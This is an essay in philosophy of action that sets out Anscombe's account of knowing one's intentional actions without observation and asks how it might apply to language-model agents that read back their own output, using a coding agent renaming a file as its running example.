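# Knowing one's own actions without observation, and language models that read back their own output

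## How a person and a language model might each know what they are doing

Practical knowledge is a person's knowledge of what they are intentionally doing. The modern debate about it began with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which she argued that people do not find out about their own actions in the way they find out about other people's. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now run commands, edit files and report on the results, which raises the question of how they might know what they are doing. They are very different agents from people, producing text a piece at a time and taking each piece back in as input.

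Someone who writes a postcard with their eyes shut can still say what they are writing. They have to look to learn whether the lines overlap or the pen has run dry, but not to learn that they are writing to their sister about the weather. Anscombe thought that once people know something of the matter they are acting on, observation aids them in action generally as the eyes aid them in writing. Haddock quotes the passage in *Knowledge Aided by Observation*.

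A user asks a software agent, a program built around a language model that can run commands on a computer, to fix a failing test. The test tries to load a file called date_utils.py, but the project contains only dateutils.py. The agent writes that it will rename the file, issues the command, and receives only the code 0, which usually means that a command succeeded. It runs the test again and the test passes. If the user interrupts to ask what it is doing, the agent will very likely answer that it is renaming the file so that the test can load it. This sounds like the postcard writer's answer, but the agent could have got it by reading, because everything it has written so far is part of its input when it answers.

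Anscombe claimed that people know their intentional actions without observation, meaning that this knowledge does not rest on perceiving, or inferring from, a separate sign of the action. She also claimed that this knowledge is practical rather than speculative, meaning that it is "the cause of what it understands" and does not derive from its object, as knowledge by sight or testimony does.

Whether knowledge rests on observation is a separate question from whether it helps bring about what is known, and the difference matters a good deal for a language model that reads its own output. Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’*, points out that people also know the position of their limbs without observation, but knowing that a knee is bent does not make it bent. Schwenkler, in *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’*, argues that knowledge that rests on perception can still be practical,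 because of the part it plays in bringing the action about.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A common word is often a single token, while an unusual string such as dateutils.py may take several.

To get the next token, software runs the network over all the tokens so far: the instructions, the user's request, and whatever the model has already written in reply. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, explains this step, called a forward pass, in detail. The network starts with a list of numbers (a vector) for each token and revises it through many layers. The resulting vectors, one for each position at each layer, are called activations. After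 the last layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The better the match, the higher that token's score. The calculation is *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the last position's vector, *W* holds the stored vectors, *b* is a fixed adjustment for each token, and *z* is the list of scores. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

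Their toy example has a context of three tokens, "refund order please", and a vocabulary of four, each naming an action a customer-service agent might take. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give probabilities of about 64% for looking up the order, 20% for escalating the case, 14% for asking the customer to clarify and 2% for denying the request.

Attention lets the last position carry information about earlier tokens as well as the last one. Each position produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares a position's query with its own key and those of earlier positions, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. In one such step in the toy example, the position of "please" gives 44% of its weight to "order", 31% to "refund" and 25% to itself. A real model does this many times in every layer. Information flows only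 forwards through the text, since no position can attend to a later one.

It follows that the keys and values at earlier positions stay the same when a new token arrives. Serving software therefore keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of ways to manage this memory, explains that at each step the new query attends to the cached keys and values of the user's prompt and of the model's own earlier tokens, and each layer then adds one more entry. Because the cache contains vectors, a later position can use things the network computed at an earlier one, not just the identity of the token there. The purpose of the cache is to avoid recomputation, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains. If the cache were erased, running the same network over the same tokens would reproduce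 its entries, apart from small numerical differences.

The forward pass produces a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks one, usually using a random number, in a step called sampling. It adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again. The network receives the chosen token only on this next pass, in the same way that it receives a token the user typed.

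When the agent in the example writes "I will rename the file", the activations in one forward pass make "rename" more or less probable, and a later forward pass has "rename" in its input. The network never outputs the whole sentence at once. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10<sup>94</sup> different twenty-token continuations, but at each step the model outputs only a set of probabilities for the next token. Its activations may well contain more information than its output does.

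### How text becomes action

The model's text can't rename anything by itself, so the agent needs a second program around the model, often called a harness, to carry out what the model writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a description of each tool, a note on permissions, the current working directory and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, and it may write out some reasoning first. A tool call is also text, in a fixed format such as the name of the shell tool followed by a command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a message instead of another call. Bolin's example of such a closing message is "I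 added the architecture.md you asked for", in which the agent reports its own completed action.

Codex normally sends the entire history with every request, so the request does not depend on any stored record of the conversation. Its engineers try to add new material only at the end, which keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one and lets the server save time by reusing earlier computation. When the file-renaming agent reports success, its input therefore contains the user's request, its own reasoning, the command and the reply. But a long job can exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can use in one call. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one meant to preserve the model's understanding of what went before. An agent that renamed a file two hundred commands ago may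 have only this condensed version to rely on.

Writing a command is also different from carrying it out. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish three stages: the model generates text, the software parses the text into an action, and the environment returns an observation that depends on both the action and the environment's own state. If the folder is read-only, the model can write a correct command and the file will still keep its old name. The model can find out what happened on the disk only from what the harness puts into the prompt.

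### Four things an agent might know

"What it is doing" covers several things, and a system might know some of them and not others. Asking which ones does not assume that a language model has intentions or knows anything at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three forms of intention: intention for the future, intentional action, and the further intention with which someone acts. These correspond to what an agent is about to do, what it is doing, and why. Haddock's discussion adds what the agent has done.

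If the model knows that it is going to rename the file before it has written anything about renaming, that knowledge must be in its activations, because the transcript doesn't yet mention the plan. Once the model has announced the plan, anyone who can read the context window can predict the command. An experiment done after the announcement therefore reveals little about whether the model knew beforehand.

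A model could also predict its own action correctly without knowing it in the way the postcard writer does. Anscombe distinguishes an expression of intention from an estimate of the future by the kind of justification, if any, that the speaker would give for it. A programmer who has watched many coding agents could look at the failing test and guess that this one will rename the file. The model could correctly make the same guess about itself from the same evidence.

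An agent's action can span many tokens. When it has written the old name in the command but not yet the new one, it is already renaming the file. It is also fixing the test, and has been since it started on the error message. This way of talking is imprecise even for people, since a pedestrian can be crossing the road and never reach the other side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe saw no sharp line between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" when someone offers them as the reason for doing something else. When a model is partway through an action, it can read the part it has written, but the rest does not exist yet. The agent may also know what it is doing under one description but not another. If a second program loads the file under its old name, the command that fixes the test also breaks that program, and the agent may know only that it is fixing the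 test.

Haddock argues that anyone who is doing something has already done some smaller thing along the way. A person who is opening a window has perhaps unscrewed the lock, or at least turned the screw a little. People can often see how far they have got, but not always. Haddock borrows an example from the philosopher John McDowell in which a boulder that someone has pushed disappears over the brow of a hill. The software agent is in a similar position, because once it issues the command, it can't see the file until the reply arrives. A person would also have to go and look, so a model that learns from a tool result that the file has moved is not showing a special failing. But the agent has also written the command, and in this respect it is much more like the postcard writer, who can say what they have just written without opening their eyes. It is harder to say whether the model has any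 counterpart to that ability or can only consult its own text.

The fourth thing is the reason for the action. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down because he is pumping water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* presents practical knowledge as the man's grasp of this whole order of means and ends, so in knowing what he is doing he also knows why. In the agent's case, the order might be writing the command to rename the file, renaming the file so that the test can load it, and getting the test to pass because the user asked. Much of that chain may already be in the transcript.

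Anscombe observed that someone who asks "Why?" may want evidence rather than a reason for acting. If a user asks an agent why it thinks it is renaming a file, the agent can fairly cite evidence by answering "because the command is in my transcript." If the user asks why it is renaming the file, "so that the test can load it" gives a reason for acting. Models easily produce sentences that give such reasons, but a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model drew on whatever led to the command or on a fresh reading of the transcript.

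A language model processes its context window on every forward pass, so in one sense everything it does depends on reading. A person also has to hear a request before acting on it, and nobody concludes that they know their own action by hearing. Reading an instruction is likewise no problem if the model uses it as something to carry out rather than as evidence for predicting what it will do. The problem arises when the model reads tokens that already record the action or its purpose (the announcement, the written reasoning, the command or the tool's reply). The question is which of these a model could know without reading such a record: what it is about to do, what it is doing, what it has done, and why.

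## What Anscombe meant by knowing one's actions without observation

Whether a model observes its action when it reads a record of it depends on what counts as observation. Anscombe used "observation" to mean something narrower than finding out through the senses. She introduced the idea of knowledge without observation in §8 of *Intention* with an example unrelated to intention, knowing that one's knee is bent.

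Anscombe wanted to pick out intentional actions as the ones to which a special sense of the question "Why?" applies. Identifying them with words like "willed" or "voluntary" would have been circular. As Moran explains in *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’*, she therefore began with a wider class, the things true of a person that the person knows without observation. This class includes intentional actions, but also things like the position of one's own knee.

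### Limb position

Suppose someone felt a tingle whenever their knee was bent, and relied on the tingle to say that it was bent. Anscombe would call the tingle "separately describable", because the person could describe it without mentioning the position of their leg. She thought we can speak of observing something when such a sensation is our criterion for saying it, so she would count this case as observation. Ordinarily, people can say whether their knee is bent without relying on any such sensation.

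A person can know the position of their leg without observation even when they have feeling in it. Yin, a philosopher of perception, reads Anscombe as allowing that we have sensations of position, but holding that we don't usually use them as clues to identify the position. Nerves also carry signals from the joint to the brain, but on Anscombe's definition this doesn't by itself make the knowledge observational, because a person can depend on a signal without using it as a sign.

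Anscombe took the example from her teacher, Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* (Teichman, 2022) compares §8 with Wittgenstein's late notes, and the two match closely. In one note Wittgenstein swings his index finger gently back and forth. He feels almost nothing, perhaps a slight tension in the fingertip and nothing in the joint, yet he can describe the movement exactly. The feeling contains far less than the description, so the description can hardly come from it. An imagined opponent insists that he must feel the movement or he wouldn't know about it. Wittgenstein answers that "knowing" here only means being able to describe the movement.

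Anscombe distinguished knowing something without observation from merely being able to say it. People can say where they have a pain, but she did not count this as knowledge, because she thought it makes sense to speak of knowledge only where we can contrast "he knows" with "he (merely) thinks he knows". For example, a patient waking from an anaesthetic may say that their leg is lying flat, then see that a nurse has propped it up. The patient only thought they knew where their leg was. A sincere report of pain leaves no comparable room for correction. Wittgenstein likewise thought it wrong to say "I know where I am feeling pain" but right to say "I know where you touched my arm".

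Teichman turns this into two definitions. A person *can say* something if they can vouch for it with unique authority and without grounds. They *know it without observation* if, in addition, what they say can turn out wrong in exceptional cases, so that they or someone else can correct it. This is an odd sort of knowledge, since most accounts of knowledge require a justification and here the person has none to give. Teichman thinks much of the resistance to Anscombe comes from readers who expect all knowledge to be justified true belief.

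People can know some causes without observation, as well as facts about their limbs. For example, they know in this way that a loud bang made them jump. When they jerk while falling asleep, they know about the movement without observation, but they don't know its cause that way. Anscombe used this difference to identify one kind of involuntary movement without using the word "involuntary" in the explanation.

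### From limbs to actions

A pedestrian notices that they are operating the traffic lights by crossing the road. If someone asks why they are operating the lights, they can reject the question by replying that they knew they were doing it only because they observed it. This reply implies that they weren't operating the lights intentionally, whereas nobody would give it if asked why they were crossing the road.

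In §28, Anscombe makes the general claim that people can say what they are intentionally doing without looking to see. She illustrates it with an example that Schwenkler (2011) quotes at length in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*. Someone opens a window, and a person who hears the noise calls out to ask what they are doing. They reply "Opening the window" without first asking themselves what this body is bringing about and then discovering that it is the opening of a window. But the window also throws a spot of light on a wall, and someone who can see only the wall asks what they are doing to make the light appear. To answer that, they have to find out, perhaps by looking at the wall and working out that opening the window causes the light, much as anyone else in the room would.

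A person can open a window and cast a spot of light with the same movement of the arm. The person knows about the movement without observation under the description "opening the window", but by observation under the description "casting a spot of light".

The postcard case, in which someone writes with his eyes shut, makes the same point about an action that leaves a mark in the world. In §29 Anscombe says that the writer knows what he writes without using his eyes. She is raising difficulties for herself in that section, but Teichman thinks she asserts this in her own voice.

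Moran thinks the knee was a poor example to start with. In *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’* he points out that Anscombe puts several different things under one heading: awareness of one's limbs, knowledge of what one is going to do, and knowledge of what one is doing now, which includes something happening beyond one's own body. Suppose someone is painting a wall yellow. They can feel how their arm is moving, and before they opened the tin they could say that they were going to paint the wall yellow. Neither seems very mysterious. Their claim that the wall is now getting a coat of yellow is harder to explain, because it is about the wall.

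### The difficulty, premise by premise

The yellow wall is Anscombe's own example. She grants that "known without observation" may be a fair description of how we know the position of our limbs, and then asks whether it is reasonable to say it of painting a wall yellow, or of any action whose description goes beyond a bodily movement. Schwenkler sets the problem out as an argument:

1. Many actions require changes in the world beyond the movements of one's body. Nobody is painting a wall yellow unless yellow paint is going onto it.
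2. An agent will often know only through perception that these changes are taking place.
3. So an agent will often know only through perception what they are intentionally doing.

If "without observation" means "without perception", the conclusion contradicts Anscombe. A defender of Anscombe has to deny one of the premises or explain why the conclusion doesn't follow.

The first premise seems vulnerable to counterexamples. A pedestrian can be crossing the road but never reach the other side, and a painter who runs out of paint after one strip was still painting the wall yellow. So perhaps an agent can know what they are doing without knowing much about what has happened so far.

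This helps with interruptions but not with everything. Schwenkler borrows a contrast from the philosopher Kevin Falvey. If someone puts the kettle on but the phone rings and the tea never gets made, they can still say later that they were making tea. If the stove was broken all along, they can say only that they were trying to make tea. Likewise, the painter who has picked up white paint by mistake is trying to paint the wall yellow, and doing some of what it takes, but isn't painting it yellow. Schwenkler (2012), in *Non-Observational Knowledge of Action*, adds that ordinary verbs differ in how much error they allow. A person can be walking *to* a building while heading in quite the wrong direction, but they are walking *toward* it only if they are getting closer.

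Anscombe also rejected the easy way of denying the premise, which is to say that people really do, in some special sense, whatever they think they are doing. On this view, someone who believes they are moving a toe is moving it "in a certain sense" even while it stays still. She called this a "false avenue of escape". It would protect the agent's knowledge by making it knowledge only of the agent's own opinion.

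### An intention known from inside and a result seen from outside

A more tempting answer divides the action into what the painter intends, which they know without observation, and what is happening to the wall, which they learn by looking. Schwenkler finds this view stated explicitly in *Knowing What I Am Doing*, a 1963 paper by the philosopher Keith Donnellan. It accounts for the white paint, since the painter was right about the intention and wrong about the wall. It also explains why people seem so sure of what they are doing even though their actions can easily go wrong.

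Anscombe considers this division in §29 and calls it "a mad account". On this account, painting a wall yellow consists of an intention, which the painter knows from inside, and a yellow wall, which the painter also wanted and now sees. The painter would then be willing the wall to be yellow in the way someone might stare at an object and will it to move. Anscombe says this is the only sense she can give to "willing" a result, and people who paint walls are obviously not doing it.

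*Elizabeth Anscombe and the Classical Will*, an essay on §29, raises a related problem. On the divided view, both the act and its result are intended, so to know the whole intentional action a person must know the result *as* something intended. Observation can't supply this knowledge, because a painter who looks at the wall sees only what a neighbour would see, that it is yellow.

It is also unclear where to separate an action from its results. If the yellow on the wall is only a result, then the movement of the brush seems to be one too, and perhaps the movement of the arm. In §30 Anscombe uses an example to show that it is wrong to keep pushing the intention back in this way. A physiologist wants someone to lower their arm at the speed at which it would fall, and builds a device in which an object stays level only if the person moves a handle in just that way. The physiologist tells them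 only to keep the object level. After some practice the person can do it, and can say much more exactly what they are doing to the object than what their arm is doing. On the divided view they should know the arm movement directly and work out its effect, but they may not have thought about their arm at all.

This example counts heavily against restricting knowledge without observation to bodily movements. The restriction would also do little to rule out error. As Schwenkler notes, a person can try to move an arm that someone has tied down and anaesthetised, and be wrong about whether it moved. If the chance of failure means that we know about walls only by looking, the same is true of arms, and the bare intention is all we can know without observation.

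Against all this Anscombe sets the slogan "I do what happens". When a person opens a window, the opening of the window is what they do. There isn't a private doing on one side and a public happening on the other, at least where the description of what happens is the very one that the person would give of their action. The painter and the neighbour therefore know the same thing, that this person is painting the wall yellow, though they know it in different ways. The slogan doesn't promise that whatever a person intends will happen. (It has other readings. *What am I and What am I doing?* argues that nobody can understand it without Anscombe's later view that the word "I" does not refer to anything.)

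Anscombe worried about this too, and asked how there could be two knowledges of exactly the same thing. Her own starting point, our knowledge of the position of our limbs, helps her more than she seems to have noticed. In a note to *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’*, Moran remarks that Anscombe had already described limb position as something people know in two very different ways, and he credits the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse with the same observation. A patient can say that their knee is bent while the doctor sees that it is, and nobody concludes that there are two facts about the knee.

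Anscombe's formula "I do what happens" describes what the agent knows, not how they know it. She was right that "I'm painting the wall yellow" reports more than an intention. If it reported only an intention, the person with the white paint would have been correct. But the more the claim covers, the more we need to explain how anyone could make it without looking at the wall.

### Knowing from ability, from reasons and from sight

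Kieran Setiya and Sarah Paul have tried to answer by denying the second premise, that agents often need perception to know about the further changes. Setiya holds that intending to do something involves believing that one is doing it or will do it, and that knowing how to do it, and knowing that one can, entitles one to that belief. Paul holds that agents infer what they are doing, often unconsciously, from what they intend and from what they know about their abilities and circumstances. Both accounts fit an ordinary painter rather well. A painter who has a tin of yellow paint and knows how to use a brush hardly needs to inspect the wall to find out what they are doing.

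Schwenkler gives a harder example. Suppose the painter means to get a perfectly uniform shade, which is difficult even for a professional. They may believe they are doing it and know they are able to, but not know they are managing it this time until they see how the paint is going on. A sailor steering through a narrow passage in a storm likewise needs to see where the boat is heading. Yet when the painter and the sailor succeed, they do so intentionally. Another weakness of Paul's account is that it leaves very little difference between knowing one's own action and knowing someone else's, because once the painter has told the neighbour what they intend, the neighbour can draw the same inference from the same facts.

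Moran accepts that people need observation to know what happens, but denies that this makes their knowledge of their actions observational. An event is intentional under some descriptions and not others, and he thinks the agent can't learn which by looking at it. He uses David Velleman's case of a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing. The man can see the street signs and which way he is facing, but he can't work out from these where he was going or why. On this view, anyone can see yellow spreading over the wall, but no one can know just by looking that the painter is doing up a nursery.

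Schwenkler objects that the example of the walker shows less than this. The walker has stopped acting, so there may no longer be any intentional action for him to see. It doesn't follow that, while he was still on his way somewhere, he knew something about what he was doing that perception couldn't have given him. This criticism of the example seems fair, but Moran's point about descriptions survives at least in part. Schwenkler himself describes someone who looks into an office and sees a man staring out of the window with his hands behind his head. The man has known all along that he is writing a paper, but the visitor can't see this. Moran leaves open how the painter knows about the paint. If the painter knows the description without observation but learns by looking that anything fits it, we are close to Donnellan's division again.

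Anscombe herself held that perception aids agents' knowledge of their actions but is not what that knowledge rests on. Before people act, they may rely on any amount of observation to learn how things stand and what will happen if they do this or that, as the painter did by reading the label on the tin. While they act, she says near the end of the book, they normally use their senses the whole time. But even then, she distinguished the account they could give of what they are doing, without consulting observation, from an account of exactly what is happening to the material at that moment. She classed what they learn about the material through their senses as speculative knowledge.

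Falvey compares knowing one's own actions to working through a mathematical proof. Someone working through a proof on paper needs to see the lines, but "I saw these marks on the page" is not one of the premises. The painter similarly needs their eyes to keep the brush off the window frame and to catch the drips. But if asked how they knew they were painting the wall yellow, they would probably find the question strange, and "I looked" would be a strange answer.

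Sometimes, however, it is the right answer. In *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’*, Schwenkler adapts Anscombe's story of a man who pumps poisoned water into the supply of a house. The man learns that the pipe is often broken and is given a gauge that shows the level of poison at the other end. He pumps and watches the level rise. If we ask how he knows that he is filling the cistern, he can give the gauge reading as his grounds. If the painter had heard that half the tins in the van were mislabelled, they would likewise look at the first stroke to find out whether they were painting the wall yellow. Falvey concedes that in difficult or unfamiliar conditions an agent's claim may need this sort of support.

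One can still reply that perception only gives agents knowledge of what they have achieved. The philosopher Michael Thompson imagines someone pressing hard on a stack of carbon paper to make ten copies, who checks the bottom sheets and goes over the faint ones again. He knows all along that he is making ten copies and checks only how far he has got. This is convincing about the copies, but Schwenkler answers that the man at the pump wants to know whether he is filling the cistern *now*, and he isn't if the pipe has burst.

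I think these cases show that Anscombe's claim is too strong if it means that perception never grounds anyone's knowledge of their intentional action. The claim remains plausible for the ordinary painter with a reliable tin.

 

Schwenkler proposes keeping the phrase "without observation" but distinguishing observation from perception. In *Perception and Practical Knowledge* he takes up an example from the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy. A conductor has to hear the orchestra to conduct it, but listens in order to shape what comes next, while a member of the audience waits to find out how the music will go. Schwenkler calls the conductor's listening perceiving without observing, since an observer takes in something that is happening independently of them. By this standard, the painter who watches the shade go on is not observing either, because they are watching in order to get it right.

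An example of Schwenkler's gives the proposal some support. A visitor to an unfamiliar campus sets off for a colleague's office, hoping that this is the way, and then sees the colleague come out of the building ahead. Now the visitor knows that they are walking toward the office. They may also read on a plaque that they are walking where a famous philosopher used to take an afternoon stroll. They learn both facts by sight, but only the first concerns what they set out to do, and it would be odd to say that they know both in just the same way. However, the proposal uses "observation" in a different sense from §8, and Schwenkler acknowledges that Anscombe never gave up the idea that this knowledge is independent of the senses.

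### A test of observation

The issue is mostly whether the agent learns the fact from a separate sign, and whether they would simply correct their claim to fit that sign if it contradicted what they had said.

A sign is separate, in the sense of the tingling knee, if one can describe it without already describing the fact. The agent must also rely on the sign, and having open eyes or active nerves is not enough to show this. One way to test for reliance is to change the sign without changing the fact. If a doctor produces the tingle in a straight leg and the patient says the knee is bent, the patient was relying on the tingle. The test requires some care with actions, because changing what painters see may also change how they paint.

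The question about correction comes from §32, where Anscombe contrasts a shopper's list with a detective's record of what the shopper buys. In the same section, someone says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. She holds that the mistake is in what the person did, since it did not match what they said. A pedestrian who believes that they are operating the traffic lights, and then learns that the lights run on a timer, only has to give up a belief. The painter who finds white on the wall is a mixed case, because they must take back the claim that they are painting it yellow but will also go and get the other tin. The test is therefore whether the agent would correct the claim and do nothing else.

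People rely on a sign to tell that there is a spot of light on the wall, and they would just correct what they said if they were wrong. Anyone would call this observation. People need no sign to tell that their knee is bent, so they know it without observation, although someone who looks down and sees a straight leg will also just correct what they said. Someone opening a window in the ordinary way needs no sign to know what they are doing, and wouldn't just correct what they said if they were wrong. A lucky guess needs no sign either, so asking about a sign can rule out observation but can't show that a claim is knowledge.

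The man with the gauge learns from a separate sign that he is filling the cistern, and if the needle stops rising, he will attend to the pump. Anscombe would call this knowledge speculative, while Schwenkler would call it practical and, in his sense, non-observational. In such a case, giving the two answers separately is more informative than arguing over the word.

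## Practical knowledge as the cause of what it understands

Schwenkler calls the knowledge of the man at the pump practical, even though the man learns what he is doing from a gauge. Anscombe's account of what makes knowledge practical begins in §32 of *Intention*, with the example of the shopper's list and the detective's list.

### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe describes a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the two lists match and both include "butter", but the man has margarine in his basket. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word in his record, but the shopper can't correct his by changing his list, because his mistake is in what he did. Anscombe takes this idea of a mistake in action from Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle.

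She adds the restriction that the mismatch must be the only thing wrong. As Schwenkler notes, a man who comes home without butter because the shop had none, or because he decided it wasn't worth buying, has not made a mistake in his shopping.

Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the term with the same two lists. The detective's record has to match what is in the basket, whereas the shopper has to fill the basket to match the list.

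Practical knowledge can't consist only in direction of fit. Anscombe says that a man's shopping list stands in the same relation to his shopping whether he wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him, in which case it is an order. But an order isn't knowledge, as she also says and as Hubbs (2016) emphasises in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*. A list left on the kitchen table still has the right direction of fit, but having written it doesn't give anyone knowledge of what is in the basket.

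The shopper's knowledge as he shops is a better candidate. Schwenkler imagines him reaching into the display case and thinking he is picking up butter. If he finds that it is margarine, he will put it back and look for butter, unless he decides that margarine will do. Another man might pick something out of the case just to see what it is. He may also think at first that he has picked up butter, but when he reads the label he will only change his mind about what he is holding. Both men had the same thought, but only the shopper was using it to get butter.

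### What Anscombe took from Aquinas

Anscombe complained that modern philosophy has "an incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge", in which the facts always come first and knowledge has to agree with them. She found an alternative in the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who described practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands".

Aquinas held that God knows created things by knowing what he makes. People usually come to know a thing by taking something in from it, but Aquinas thought God couldn't learn this way because God depends on nothing outside himself. Augustine had already said that creatures exist because God knows them, rather than God knowing them because they exist. Aquinas compares God to an architect, whose knowledge comes before the house and sets the standard for it, while everyone else learns about the house from the finished building.

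Schwenkler finds in Aquinas's discussion three ways that knowledge can be practical. It is practical in its object if the knower could make the thing, in its manner if the knower is thinking about how to make it, and in its purpose if the knower is thinking about it in order to make it. An architect who only defines and classifies houses is thinking about something that could be built, but not about how to build it. A builder who works out how to build a certain house purely out of interest has knowledge that is practical in its object and manner but speculative in its purpose.

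Schwenkler gives the example of Vashti, who is cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. She needs to know that it is an egg to crack it intentionally, but this knowledge is speculative because she has no power to turn anything into an egg. Power over what one knows about doesn't alone make the knowledge practical either. Anscombe describes someone who is pushed down a bank by another person, enjoys the slide and lets it happen. They could perhaps stop, and they know that they are sliding, but they aren't using this knowledge to slide. Schwenkler concludes that people's knowledge of their intentional actions is practical because it concerns something in their power and serves to get it done.

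The comparison with God is limited because human builders need materials they didn't make. Schwenkler thinks Anscombe forgets this in §45, where she imagines someone directing the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting any reports. She calls this person's knowledge of what is done practical knowledge, though she admits that the case is very improbable. But however well the director planned the building, they don't know that a wall is standing if it collapsed overnight. Aquinas held that a human maker could know a particular object without taking anything in from it only if they produced the whole of it, including its matter.

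### Two readings of "cause"

In ordinary English, "cause" usually means what Aristotelians call an efficient cause, something that brings about an effect, as an axe blow fells a tree. Thomas Hobbes explained voluntary movement this way in *Leviathan*. He thought that walking and speaking begin in the imagination, with small motions inside the body that come before the visible ones. If "cause" has this sense in Anscombe's phrase, practical knowledge is a mental state that sets the body moving.

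Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, describes how a causal theorist might explain an agent's knowledge of what they are going to do. The agent intends to do something in a certain sort of situation, intentions of that kind reliably cause the action in such situations if nothing intervenes, and the agent is aware of both the intention and the situation. Newstead regards this account as foreign to Anscombe, who thought the link between intending and doing was more than reliable. If people's intentions didn't normally lead to the corresponding actions, nobody could identify them as intentions to do those things.

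A formal cause, in Aristotle's sense, is what makes some material the kind of thing it is. Anscombe compares human actions to writing on a blackboard. A bag of apples would be one bag of apples even if nobody had ever asked what anything weighed, but without words, the marks on the board would be only chalk, and nobody could ask what was written there. She thought that human actions depend in a similar way on the question "Why?". Someone making an omelette could move their hand exactly as Vashti does, but Vashti's understanding of what she is doing makes her action soufflé-making. She is moving her hand to crack the egg, cracking the egg to make the soufflé, and making the soufflé for her daughter. Without that understanding, her hand and the egg might still move in the same way, but she would not be doing one thing in order to do another.

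Most commentators take Anscombe to mean a formal cause. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on §§44–48, argues that she meant both.

Experimenters could in principle test the efficient reading by changing the state, holding everything else fixed, and looking for a change in the movements. If the state only ever appeared after the movement, that would count against the reading. The state wouldn't have to appear much before the movement, since a state may also sustain an action that is under way. However, even a clear effect would not show that the movement was intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and becomes so nervous at having this intention that they shake. The intention causes the intended movement, but the person does not shake intentionally.

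The formal reading would need different evidence. A film of Vashti's hand might fit the omelette as well as the soufflé, so one would have to ask her why she was doing it, or watch how she responded to news. Anscombe suggests a test of the second kind for the man pumping poisoned water. If he denies that he is poisoning the people in the house, one can tell him that the poison is old and won't work. If he then swears and goes to find a better poison, his denial was false. Anscombe grants that the test can fail, because he may hide his reaction or give up his plan on the spot.

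The formal reading is also incomplete. Anscombe had seen notes of a lecture in which Wittgenstein imagined leaves saying "Now I'll go this way ... now I'll go that way" as the wind blew them about. She thought this a bad analogy for people if it implied that the leaves would have moved the same way without the thoughts. Schwenkler goes further, arguing that the wind would still be carrying the leaves even if they thought of their journey as having a purpose and stages. What agents think they are doing must also make a difference to how they move. This is a good reason to prefer the combined reading, whatever Anscombe intended.

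Anscombe could accept that much and still deny that an intention is an inner event that comes before the action. *What am I and What am I doing?* explains that readers come to *Intention* inclined to think of an intention as something in the mind that causes or accompanies certain movements, whereas Anscombe argues that the word marks a form in which people describe events. Vashti may never have run through the steps from hand to breakfast before picking up the egg. The order is in what she does while she is doing it, and her answers to "Why?" bring it out. If the order were missing, adding an inner event would not supply it, since the event might merely accompany the movements, like the thoughts of the leaves, or cause them in the wrong way, as with the nervous signaller.

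Michael Thompson goes further. According to *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that to intend to do something is already to be in the process of doing it, so the intention can't be the efficient cause of the whole process. People do say "I'm visiting the zoo next Thursday" before they have done anything about it. But it is hard to say what process someone is in the middle of when they intend not to be hit by a car on the way home. Someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book also seems to have an intention without having started to act. Largely because of cases like these, most philosophers of action now treat intention as a mental state.

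### Expectation, belief, inference or intention

David Velleman treated intention as a mental state and at first explained its relation to the agent's knowledge by saying that an intention is an expectation that makes itself true. It arises from a desire for its own fulfilment, and the agent understands it in that way. According to Velleman, people also have a general desire to know what they are doing, so once they expect to go for a walk, they have a motive to go, because otherwise they would be wrong. In later work he replaced this desire with an aim the person need not be aware of. Velleman's account gives Anscombe's phrase "the cause of what it understands" a literal meaning if "cause" is read as efficient cause.

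The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that the same motive should make people do things they expect but don't intend. If I expect to trip over the step, for example, I should feel drawn to trip. Velleman's definition doesn't count this expectation as an intention, because it didn't arise from a wish to fall. A defender can add that the wish to stay upright is much stronger. But it is still odd to suppose that there is any pull towards tripping for that wish to overcome.

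H. P. Grice raised a more general worry about every theory on which deciding to do something involves coming to believe that one will do it. He said that such a theory turns decision into "licensed wishful thinking", since the belief comes before sufficient evidence for it. Velleman replies that one may form such a belief if one knows that it will be true and that one will have the evidence once one has formed it. Rae Langton develops the argument that people could then decide to leap a great chasm with no evidence that they were able to, provided they knew that believing they would clear it would carry them across, which looks more like faith than like deciding to go for a walk.

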